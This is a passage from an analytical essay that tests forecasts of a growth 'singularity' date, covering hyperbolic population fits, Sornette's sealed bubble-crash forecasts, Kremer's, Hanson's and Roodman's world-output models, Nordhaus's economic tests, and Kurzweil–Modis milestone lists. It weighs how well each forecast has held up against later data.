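Even the population and stock-price results, which agree, come from different kinds of fit. The authors fitted population itself but the logarithm of the stock index. Their population curve goes to infinity at t_c, while their Dow Jones curve ends in 2053 at a finite level of about 80 billion, compared with 11,000 in early 2000. They advised taking the Dow Jones curve near that point with a "hand-full of salt". The same curve implied a level of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The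 index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. From there, reaching 100,000 by the end of 2026 would take a rise of 150 per cent in less than three years.

### Which centuries to include

Between 1958 and 1979, several researchers found or confirmed the hyperbolic pattern, with critical times from 2005 to 2027 and exponents from 0.74 to 1. Taagepera, a social scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that these critical times were too late and the exponents too high because most of the fits included data from after 1900, when growth had already begun to fall slightly short of the older pattern.

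He also objects to starting in the year 1, as most of them habitually did. That year was the high point of an earlier surge, after which population stagnated. The estimates he uses average 214 million people for the year 1 and 198 million for the year 400. When he fits only the period from 400 to 1900, the critical time is 1980 and the exponent is 0.70. The curve stays within 5 per cent of the average estimates, except during spurts in 1200–1300 and 1850 and a shortfall in 1400, after the Black Death.

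Taagepera is probably right that the later data distorted the earlier fits, but the curve he fits without them makes a worse forecast. It gives 4.2 billion people for 1960, when there were three billion, and it goes to infinity in a year when about 4.4 billion were alive. The curve agrees closely with the data for fifteen centuries, but extrapolating it by eighty years was still not safe. Leaving out the twentieth century does not settle the date either, since Yakovenko's pre-1700 curve goes to infinity more than a thousand years after Taagepera's. Taagepera does not expect an infinite population and bends his curve towards a ceiling of 10.2 billion, but ceilings fitted to growth curves are often unstable too.

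### Crash forecasts under seal

Nobody can check a critical time in the 2050s for decades, but the same technique applied to financial markets produces forecasts that can be checked within weeks or months. In theory, investors imitate one another during a bubble, so rising prices attract buyers who push prices up even faster. The formula is again a power of the time left with log-periodic waves, fitted to the logarithm of the price. In this version, the price stays finite at t_c and only its growth rate goes to infinity. The critical time is then the most likely time for the bubble to end, either in a crash or in a milder levelling off.

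Claims of success with this method were hard to judge because failures could go unreported. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, a critical review from 1998, discloses a log-periodic forecast that Japanese government bonds would crash in May 1995, which they did not. The method had worked once and failed once, and the review's main criticism was that a paper on the subject had not mentioned the failure.

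To meet this objection, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich set out to test whether they could recognise bubbles before they ended and forecast the end better than chance (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*). They scanned thousands of price series, cut each into overlapping stretches of about four months to four years, and fitted the formula to every stretch. After discarding fits with implausible constants, they made artificial copies of the data with similar random errors and fitted those too. They used the middle 60 per cent of the resulting critical times as a narrow window for the end of the bubble, and the middle 90 per cent as a wide one.

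The group kept each forecast in a private document but published the document's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A public archive recorded the date. The group had promised to reveal every forecast, good or bad, and released the documents about six months later. This prevented hindsight and selective reporting, but the group could still mark its forecasts generously because it had not defined success in advance. It acknowledged that doing so would have been better.

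The first four forecasts came due in May 2010. The dates below are the narrow windows.

| Asset | Forecast end of bubble | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Growth flattened in the window; an 11% fall came later |
| Euro-area company bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had slowed one or two months before publication |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | Price fell 13% in 68 days |
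| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | Price fell 12% in 32 days, then recovered |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes and cotton as a partial success or failure. They conceded that the bond bubble had ended before they published, though their forecast windows had allowed for that. MIT Technology Review (2010) called the results mixed, with two successes and two failures.

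Both forecasts count as hits only if an ending is defined loosely. Brazil's 11 per cent fall came about two weeks after even the wide window had closed, so that forecast succeeded only if the earlier flattening counts as the end. For gold, the wide window lasted almost eleven months, and the fall only interrupted the rise. The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) listed gold priced in Swiss francs as a bubble again that same May, and the dollar price went on rising until September 2011.

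Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) followed with a much larger batch in the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. In November 2010 they named 27 bubbles and gave end windows for 25 of them. The following May they scored the forecasts as 1, 0 or −1, on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". Of the 25 end windows, 15 got the top score, five got 0, three got −1 and two have no score.

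The 15 successes are less impressive than they look, because the 25 forecasts were not separate trials. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data, so one general fall in the markets influenced most of the scores. Also, 23 of the 25 wide windows had already opened by that day, so for most assets the forecast amounted to saying that the bubble was ending about then.

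The experiment also didn't measure how often forecasts would have succeeded by chance. The group looked for moderate bubbles because great crashes happen only once or twice a decade. But moderate corrections are common, and some will fall inside any window. A fair comparison would have placed random windows of the same lengths on similar assets and scored them the same way. Swissinfo reported that Silvio Borner, an economist at the University of Basel, thought Sornette might have gone too far in interpreting the results. Sornette told the same outlet that for someone who has recognised a bubble and means to act on it, "predicting the ultimate end point might be secondary."

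### Tests by other researchers

Feigenbaum, in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, tested whether the waves exist at all, using the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987. The theory predicts waves in both the level of the index and its changes. He tested the changes because the level can mislead: prices that wander at random also drift above and below a smooth curve for months at a time. When he left out the last year before the crash, the waves were no longer statistically significant.

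Sornette and Johansen replied that discarding the data closest to the critical time was naive, since those data contain most of the information about it. They added that they would not have made a prediction so far in advance. Feigenbaum, in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, answered that the years he had kept, 1980 to 1986, covered most of the supposed pattern.

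Sornette and Johansen make a good point about the data near t_c, but it counts against their own long-range forecasts. At the end of 1986 the crash was ten months away, about a tenth of the time from the start of 1980 to the crash. In 2000 their critical time for the Dow Jones was 53 years away, a fifth of the period from 1790 to 2053. If the 1986 forecast was premature, the 2000 forecast was too, because its critical time was proportionally further away.

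Tests on other crashes gave the method limited support. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) covers 11 crashes of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven produced fitted constants within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had specified. The formula could have predicted the index's large fall in the global financial crisis, but the study rejects the explanation that the formula's proponents give for why it should work.

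*Note on log-periodic description of 2008 financial crash* (2010) compares several markets during the crisis. The fitted critical time matched the turn in the general trend only for the Hang Seng. For the other markets, it matched a later sharp drop in prices. The note's results also differ from those of earlier studies of the same crashes, apparently because researchers had picked different low points in the price series as the troughs of the waves. The note calls the method's predictive power doubtful.

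*Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010) traces such disputes to the formula itself, which physicists call "sloppy" because very different sets of constants produce almost the same curve. The data can therefore determine the shape of the curve quite well and still leave t_c uncertain. Johansen and Sornette had found the same weakness in the plain power law, and adding the waves did not remove it.

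### From a date to an interval

Sornette's group later accepted that estimates of t_c had been unstable and replaced the single date with an interval, in *Modified profile likelihood inference and interval forecast of the burst of financial bubbles* (Filimonov, Demos and Sornette, 2017). Their method again uses trial dates. For each one, a computer finds the best values of all the other constants and calculates how probable the observed prices would then be, correcting for the uncertainty in those constants. The interval consists of the dates for which this probability is close to the maximum. If two separate groups of dates give high probabilities, the forecaster reports both as possible scenarios.

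An interval of possible end dates is clearly better than a single best date, because it shows how many dates the data allow. For the Dow Jones fits of 2001, it would almost certainly have included 2046 as well as 2053. The method was tested on artificial prices and on three famous past bubbles, which is a weaker test than sealed forecasts because everyone already knew when those bubbles had ended. The interval also assumes that the formula is correct, as does the interval that David Roodman later calculated for the critical time of world output.

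## End dates from world economic output

Population growth slowed because people stopped using extra food and income to have more children, but the world economy kept accelerating for some years longer. Economists who extrapolate long-run growth have therefore mostly turned to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong to list how long world output took to double each time. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The last of these ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still.

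A forecaster can read the slowdown since 1975 as a pause in a very old trend or as its end. The choice depends largely on why output accelerated before then.

### How growth could feed on itself

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee, proposed a more definite mechanism than the doomsday paper's coalitions. Unlike a plough, an idea can be used by everyone at once, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. If each person has the same small chance of making a discovery, doubling the population doubles the number of discoveries.

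The simplest version of the argument needs two assumptions. Let N be population and A the level of technology. When most people live at subsistence level, better technology means more food and therefore more people, so N rises in proportion to A. Each discovery also improves existing technology by a small percentage, so A grows at a yearly rate of bN, where b is a constant. Since N keeps pace with A, population grows at that rate too:

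dN/dt = bN².

This is the simple hyperbola of 1960, now with an economic reason behind it.

The argument also works for output. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each stock, taking each from 2 to 6. Because every stock has tripled, output grows by a factor of 3 × 3, to 36, compared with a factor of 4 in the previous generation.

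Textbook growth models avoid this explosion by assumption. In Robert Solow's model, which most economics students learn, technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model, so growth settles to a constant rate. Solow joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and another to say it will do so "before Christmas". If investment can improve technology, as later economists proposed, steady growth becomes a special case. Output can then explode even when ideas get harder to find, if the resources for finding them grow fast enough.

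Kremer tested his account on population estimates going back a million years and, like von Foerster, found a growth rate roughly proportional to population. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a critique by Ben Garfinkel, Roodman says Kremer's is the only earlier paper he has found that tests such a curve properly. Most authors draw a curve through the data and treat whatever is left over as error, but any curve fits if the errors can take any form. Kremer checked whether his errors looked random. If a curve levels off in 1950 but the population keeps growing, every later error has the same sign, which is good evidence that the curve is wrong.

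### Hanson's sequence of eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes the same history as a series of jumps between eras of ordinary exponential growth. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) covers GWP since two million BC and adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Era | Began to dominate | Doubling time |
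|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry is strange because of how the formula blends one era into the next. Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, since the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the fitted changeover is very gradual and reaches its halfway point only in 2020. This model's average error is 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004, though the hyperbola has fewer constants to adjust.

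In each era in the table, the world economy grew about 140 to 250 times faster than in the era before. If growth speeds up by a similar factor again, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The date of the jump is much less certain, because it depends on which feature of past eras should repeat. If industry lasts for as many doublings of GWP as hunting or farming did, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings of each era's own component instead gives 2067 or 2075. With brain growth as the precedent, these two methods give 2072 and 2120. Hanson also tried a simpler model that adds the eras together, and got 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The ten dates span two centuries, and three had already passed when he published them.

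Econlib (2004) quotes a more exact-sounding version of the forecast, in which the new era arrives within about seventy years and wealth doubles every 7 to 16 days. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly" suggests a new era within a century. Another of his models, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), bases growth on how much people are willing to invest, with no series of eras, and puts the change to very fast growth about a century and a half away.

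Hanson tested his method by refitting it to data that stopped in 1900. The simpler model then predicted that GWP would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model with gradual changeovers, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial changeover in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

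Data since 2000 also cast doubt on the growth rates. In Hanson's formula, growth at the halfway point of a changeover is the average of the old and new rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year in 2020. By Roodman's figures, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. The doubling time was rising towards twenty years when it should have been falling towards six.

A sequence of eras can also end in a singularity, as Roodman points out in reply to Garfinkel. If each era lasts about eight doublings and grows 150 times faster than the last, the next one takes about four months and the one after it less than a day. The total length of all the eras is finite, so growth becomes infinite by a fixed date, as with hyperbolic growth. Hanson thought an infinite series of eras was unreasonable and expected growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

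### Roodman's random histories

Roodman fitted a smoother model to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion and ends at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. He chose 10,000 BCE because estimates for earlier times are even more speculative, and because he thought growth would have worked differently before people had language to spread ideas.

His growth equation is, in outline,

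g = s × y^B,

where y is GWP, g is its yearly growth rate, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the curve is the simple hyperbola. Any value above 0 produces a finite-time singularity, and Roodman's estimate is about 0.55. At that value, every doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

Real history also has plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last, because an economy that shrinks in a plague has fewer resources for the next round of growth. Roodman therefore added a random shock at every moment:

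dy = s × y^(1+B) dt + random shock.

The mathematics comes from methods economists use to price stock options. The full model has four constants, and Roodman chose the values that make the observed series most probable. Each run of the model from 10,000 BCE produces a different history. In a sample of twenty runs, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by AD 5000. Roodman then generated 10,000 histories, varying the constants slightly to reflect uncertainty in the fit. The actual series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories.

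He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, a history starting in 10,000 BCE had only a 1 in 100 million chance of never exploding, and the median explosion year was 1527. Starting from actual 2019 GWP, the median is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

The range from 2031 to 2063 describes how precisely the data determine the median explosion year, so an individual simulated history can explode outside it.

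Roodman does not expect infinite output. Innovations take time to spread, and a model with time steps of realistic length produces enormous but finite output. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off, exhausted them and collapsed. He takes the singularity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow very rapidly or shrink.

### How the 2047 forecast has fared

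Roodman also checked whether the model could have predicted its own data. He fitted it to the figures up to 1700, simulated many paths to 1820 and found that the actual GWP for 1820, $741 billion, was higher than about 95 per cent of them. Repeating this for other years gave 14 results. If the model were correct, these would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. But the results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were above 90 per cent, and the four since 1990 were low. The model underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it since 1990.

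Roodman concluded that the nineteenth century broke with earlier history, and that his model is too rigid to fit a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution. This supports Hanson's division of history into eras and weakens the forecast for 2047, which assumes that one equation with constant parameters covers the whole period.

A backtest shows what this means for the end date. Refitting Roodman's model to data that stop in earlier years gives these median dates:

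| Data up to | Median explosion date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2029 | 89 |
| 1950 | 2045 | 95 |
| 1960 | 2020 | 60 |
| 1970 | 2010 | 40 |
| 1980 | 2014 | 34 |
| 1990 | 2022 | 32 |
| 2000 | 2031 | 31 |
| 2010 | 2038 | 28 |
| 2019 | 2047 | 28 |

The post-war boom moved the median date of the explosion 35 years earlier between 1950 and 1970. Over the next 49 years of data, the date moved 37 years later, so an explosion that was 40 years away in 1970 was still 28 years away in 2019. Four of the median dates, from 2010 to 2022, have passed without an explosion. One miss would mean little, since half of all outcomes should fall after a median, but all four have the same cause. Growth stopped accelerating after 1970, and a model that requires acceleration can fit this only by moving the explosion later.

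When B is 0.55, the smooth version of the equation makes the growth rate about 1.8 divided by the number of years left before the explosion. The model dates the explosion to 2047, so output should have been growing by nearly 7 per cent a year in 2020. The pandemic makes 2020 itself an unfair test, but growth had averaged only 3.7 per cent over the previous two decades. The same formula, applied to that recent rate alone, would put the explosion around 2068. The model gives an earlier date because the long historical record outweighs the slow recent decades.

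The gap has since widened. Roodman's smooth curve passes $500 trillion in 2037, which implies roughly $130 trillion for 2026 and growth of more than 8 per cent a year. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 2019, which would put GWP at only about $90 trillion in 2026.

Roodman's best defence is that earlier slowdowns in history each ended in a burst of innovation. His simulations also include slow stretches. Nobody can use fifty years of data to rule out a century-long pause, but Roodman could make the same defence in 2047 if growth had not accelerated by then.

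### How much of ancient output is conjecture

Roodman's first figure for world output, for 5000 BCE, is an estimated population of four million multiplied by $400, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for a subsistence income per person. Most people lived close to that level until about 1800, so for most of its length the output series is roughly population multiplied by a constant.

DeLong, whose series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from population growth, on the assumption that the two rise together. Output in his series can therefore accelerate just because the population estimates do, so the series gives little independent support to the population curves.

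The population figures come largely from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Garfinkel argues that the figures are guesswork for most of the world until 1800. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. When he fitted a growth equation to the population series up to 1700, he got a range of −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent. That range includes zero, so the figures before the Industrial Revolution do not rule out exponential growth. He puts little weight on this result because the data are so poor.

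The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied by comparing longer periods. World population grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over that time, starting from some 16,000 people instead of four million. This suggests that growth accelerated before industry, but the evidence for acceleration between early farming and 1500 depends heavily on the uncertain population estimate for the year 1. Christiano noted that if this estimate is far enough off that population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is quite plausible.

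The ancient figures affect the end date because they help to determine the exponent B, though it hardly matters whether the world had four million people or six million in 10,000 BCE. If output is growing at 3.7 per cent a year, the explosion is 27 years away when B is 1, about 50 years away when it is 0.55 and about 90 when it is 0.3. Roodman concedes that with data this bad, people may learn no more from sophisticated mathematics than from an informal debate.

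The recent speed-up is much better documented. World output certainly grew far faster in the twentieth century than in the Middle Ages, but the figures cannot show whether growth sped up along one curve or through a few separate changes. Garfinkel thinks separate changes are at least about as plausible as a single hyperbola with random noise. If the pattern was not a hyperbola, he considers an irregular one more likely than a neat series of exponentials. He also points out that the population surge after 1500 owed much to the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which could happen only once.

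### Whether acceleration ended around 1960

Kremer's mechanism suggests an explanation for the slowdown. More output supports more people, and more people have more ideas, which raise output again. In the twentieth century, richer families had fewer children, the population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, and extra output no longer brought extra inventors. On this account, economic acceleration had always depended on population acceleration and had to stop soon after it. Old trends placed an economic singularity in the early twenty-first century, but the feedback that would have led to it had in effect ended around 1960.

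The account also explains why the Industrial Revolution did not keep growth accelerating indefinitely. Machines let each worker produce more, and output began to grow faster than any population could, so incomes rose. But machines such as tractors replace workers without producing new ideas, so an economy that spent its surplus on them instead of on raising more children slowly lost the source of its acceleration.

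The timing fits fairly well, since the shortest doubling of world output ended in 1975. But the broken loop cannot be the whole explanation. The world now has nearly three times as many people as in 1960, and a larger share of them work in research. If discoveries came in proportion to people, as Kremer's simplest model assumes, technology should be improving nearly three times as fast as it did then, even if output has no effect on births. Growth has slowed instead, so either ideas have become harder to find or something else is holding growth back.

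AI could restore the loop if computers could do the work of researchers, because an economy could then turn money directly into more research without waiting for children to be born and educated. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion largely for this reason. But the machines would have to replace researchers at nearly every step, and they would have to make discoveries faster than new ones become harder to find.

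Even if AI restarts the feedback loop, that would not support the 2047 date, which comes from a curve on which the loop never broke. The timing of an AI-driven explosion would depend on when machines can do research, and that can't be estimated from GWP figures since 10,000 BCE.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looks for early signs of such an explosion in American economic statistics. He starts with how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the economy still needs labour for tasks computers cannot do, which limits growth however cheap computing becomes. If it is above 1, businesses keep switching to computers until nearly all production depends on them. Computers then help to produce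 more computers, and growth accelerates.

Nordhaus simulated the second case with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth changes little for decades, but after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. This is a Type I explosion in Trammell and Korinek's terms, so there is no date at which output becomes infinite. Nordhaus therefore defined the singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. Growth reaches that threshold when capital's share of national income passes 80 per cent.

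As a preliminary check, he examined 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slows overall growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Even a shift of spending towards these categories could not have produced a singularity, because in his model that requires easy substitution in production.

His six tests on the production side gave these results:

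- *Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.* It should be above 1. Estimates cluster around 1 and cannot reliably be told apart from it, so the result is ambiguous.
- *Productivity growth.* It should be rising. American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014, a clear negative.
- *Capital's share of income.* It should be rising, and it was, by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000. At that pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years.
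- *Capital compared with output.* The ratio should be rising ever faster. It had fallen slowly since 1960, another negative.
- *Information capital as a share of all capital.* It should be rising, and it was, mainly because of software and other intellectual property. The trend would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent.
- *Hidden productivity growth.* If official figures were missing large improvements in computing, the industries that use computers should show unexplained gains. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration there up to 2014.

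With only two weakly positive results, both pointing about a century ahead, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

The negative results are stronger evidence than the dates. Capital's share was about 40 per cent in 2015. Its trend since 1990 was a rise of about 0.2 points a year, which would bring it to 80 per cent in the early 2200s, more than a century later than the trend since 2000 would. Nordhaus also noted that part of the rise may come from housing and measurement errors, and so have little to do with computers.

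Nordhaus's study and Roodman's differ mainly in what they count as relevant evidence. Nordhaus used a few decades of detailed figures for one country and a specific theory of how an explosion would begin, while Roodman used twelve thousand years of rough figures for the whole world and specified almost nothing about the cause. In a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant accepted that slow productivity growth counts against an early singularity and thought that, on economic grounds, the chance of one by 2100 was probably below 50 per cent. The discussion also includes the view that Nordhaus's method is not inherently more trustworthy than Roodman's, since it relies on a small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about technology.

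Nordhaus published the study in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. More recent evidence bears mostly on his productivity test. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the American economy showed no acceleration from 2002 to 2024. Annual growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Growth also exceeded that rate in most quarters of 2025, but this is still compatible with the old trend. In a simple statistical forecast for 2026 and 2027, annualised growth of 5 per cent in a single quarter is within the normal range, while 10 per cent is well outside it.

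*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across countries and periods, productivity rises by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages. This result is even less favourable to explosive growth, because a fixed yearly increase means a falling growth rate. On this evidence, productivity is the main driver of modern growth, but its growth is slower than exponential.

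Good past statistics would be less reassuring if an explosion could arrive quickly. Nordhaus expected plenty of warning because capital's share would have to rise for decades first. Hanson's model allows much less. In one example, a new era with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks begins to show in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by about a sixteenth. The year before, the effect is less than 0.4 per cent of the growth rate, far too small to notice in economic data. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

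## End dates from lists of historical milestones

Estimates of population and output become guesswork for early times, so some forecasters use the dates of historical events instead. They list major turning points from the Big Bang or the origin of life to the present and measure the pace of change by the gaps between them. They then extrapolate the trend of shrinking gaps to the date when the gap would reach zero.

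The best-known list has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet. It appears in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who took it from the physicist Theodore Modis. At about the same time, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

### From gaps to a date

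Dividing one by the gap after an event gives a rate in milestones per year. If the next event comes a million years later, the rate is a millionth of a milestone per year. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, calculated these rates for both lists and fitted a curve to each:

- Kurzweil–Modis list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

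Here t is the calendar year. Korotayev also estimated the exponent from the data, as von Foerster had done for population. He got 1.003 and 1.01, so both curves are almost exactly simple hyperbolas, which have an exponent of 1.

The last milestone on Modis's list, the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, is dated 1995. The first formula gives a rate of 2.054/34 for that year, or one milestone every 16.6 years, so the next was due around 2012. That leaves 17 years before 2029. The following gap is 8.5 years, which puts the next milestone in 2020, and others follow in 2024 and August 2026. Infinitely many more fall due before 2029, because each gap takes up almost half the time left.

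Korotayev calculated that the hyperbola accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, compared with 28 per cent for an exponential curve. But the rates span eight powers of ten, so a curve can be far off on individual gaps and still account for nearly all the variation. For example, the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens* are 1.6 million years apart on the list, but the formula gives 1.1 million.

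Misses of this size shift the implied end date by decades, even near the end of the list. With the constant at 2.054, the 125-year gap after 1775 implies an end date of 2032, the 50-year gap after 1900 implies 2003, and the 45-year gap after 1950 implies 2042. Earlier gaps constrain the date even less, because a 20 per cent error in any of them moves it by more than a century.

### Korotayev's turning point

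Korotayev had serious doubts about such lists, and he still has many objections to their choice of events and dates. He began to take them seriously when he found that two people working separately had produced lists that fit nearly the same equation. The 1960 population curve has the same shape and almost the same end date. He concludes that change on Earth has followed one simple law for four billion years, in which doubling the rate of change quadruples how fast that rate increases.

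He expects the years around 2027 to be a real turning point, after which the pace of global evolution will decline in the long term rather than become infinitely fast. He bases this on world population growth, which stopped following its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s and slowed down. He thinks the slowdown in global evolution has also begun a few decades early. Other writers on Big History, which treats the universe, life and humanity as a single story, take the curve more literally. Akop Nazaretyan expected it to become vertical around the middle of this century.

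Korotayev's comparison with population only weakly supports the date. The hyperbola does not include the falling birth rates that slowed population growth. The agreement between the end dates also depends on when the data stop. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, fitted a hyperbola to world population up to 2020 and got an end date of 2084. Korotayev himself attributes the closeness of the three dates largely to coincidence.

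### How Modis compiled his milestones

Modis's first list had 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics said the choice might be biased. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he therefore collected twelve lists from other people. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a museum timeline, a list from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and one from Paul Boyer, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist. Modis added a thirteenth list of his own, for a total of 302 dates. He sorted these into time intervals that grow longer towards the past, chosen so that each contained one cluster of dates. The clusters became his 28 "canonical" milestones, and Kurzweil later dropped the first, the Big Bang.

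To measure complexity, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. The complexity each one adds is then inversely proportional to the gap after it, so it is the same quantity as Korotayev's rate.

He fitted two curves, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. On the exponential curve, every gap is 47 per cent as long as the one before. Such gaps form a hyperbola with an end date when plotted against the calendar, just as shrinking doubling times do. On the logistic curve, the gaps shrink until about the 28th milestone and then lengthen again.

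Modis preferred the logistic curve to the exponential partly because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 per cent. He also thought the exponential curve defied common sense. It put all future milestones within less than 26 years, so people still alive in 2026 would have seen "all the change that can ever take place".

A correct curve would often have a confidence level as low as 30 per cent, so that level is no reason to reject one. The two curves differ noticeably only at the last gap, the 45 years from 1950 to 1995, for which the exponential curve gives about 29 years. That gap depends almost entirely on Modis's own list, because only one other list, Sagan's, covered the twentieth century. If Modis had added a milestone for the personal computer in 1980, he would have had gaps of 30 and 15 years, very close to the 29 and 13 that the exponential curve gives.

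### Checking the milestones now due

The dates below come from Modis's *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), which counts from the last milestone, in 1995. The 2002 article counts from 2000, so it puts the first two logistic dates at 2038 and 2083.

| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
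| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis found that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential curve had arrived, since nothing had matched the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Modis (2012) had pointed out that the curve required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. It has clearly failed, because nobody could find that many. Korotayev's hyperbola required only four by the end of 2026. The lists have no rule for what counts as a milestone, so someone who included smartphones and gene editing might find four.

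None of the logistic dates has arrived yet, but Modis has already added AI to the list of milestones. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) calls AI comparable to the Internet and expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. If the AI milestone is dated to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, it came 13 years after the exponential date and 11 years before the logistic one.

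It also makes the latest gap 27 years, much shorter than the previous gap of 45 years. The pace was therefore still rising well after 1990, where the 2002 curve put the peak. Modis has kept the bell-shaped curve and moved the peak to about the present. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) suggests that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing".

### Hindsight and the shape of the lists

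The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil chose his early events arbitrarily. People also remember recent events in finer detail. Modis lists the steam engine and electricity as separate milestones, but groups the Cambrian explosion, the first land plants, the first trees and the first reptiles into one. On Sagan's list, those events span about 240 million years.

Sagan's list also shows how much the apparent pace of change can depend on how the list is compiled. His calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, so each second stands for roughly 475 years. His entries for the last 4,800 years come about 500 years apart, one for each second, so the list shows no acceleration since the first Egyptian dynasties.

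Modis answered the charge of bias by using lists that other people had mostly made for other purposes. This defence is reasonable for the distant past but not for the twentieth century, where he relied on his own. Population and output figures also leave little doubt that change has accelerated in some sense. But the end date depends on the exact shape of the curve, which is more sensitive to the choice of events than the general finding of acceleration is.

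Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that a log-log chart of milestones like Kurzweil's makes a singularity look imminent no matter when someone draws it. The chart measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, so the period from 10 to 100 years ago takes up as much room as the period from one to ten billion years ago. Someone compiling milestones will tend to find a few events for each period.

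Suppose that each milestone on a list happened half as long ago as the one before. An event x years ago is then followed by a gap of x/2 years, so the rate is 2/x, or

rate = 2/(now − t).

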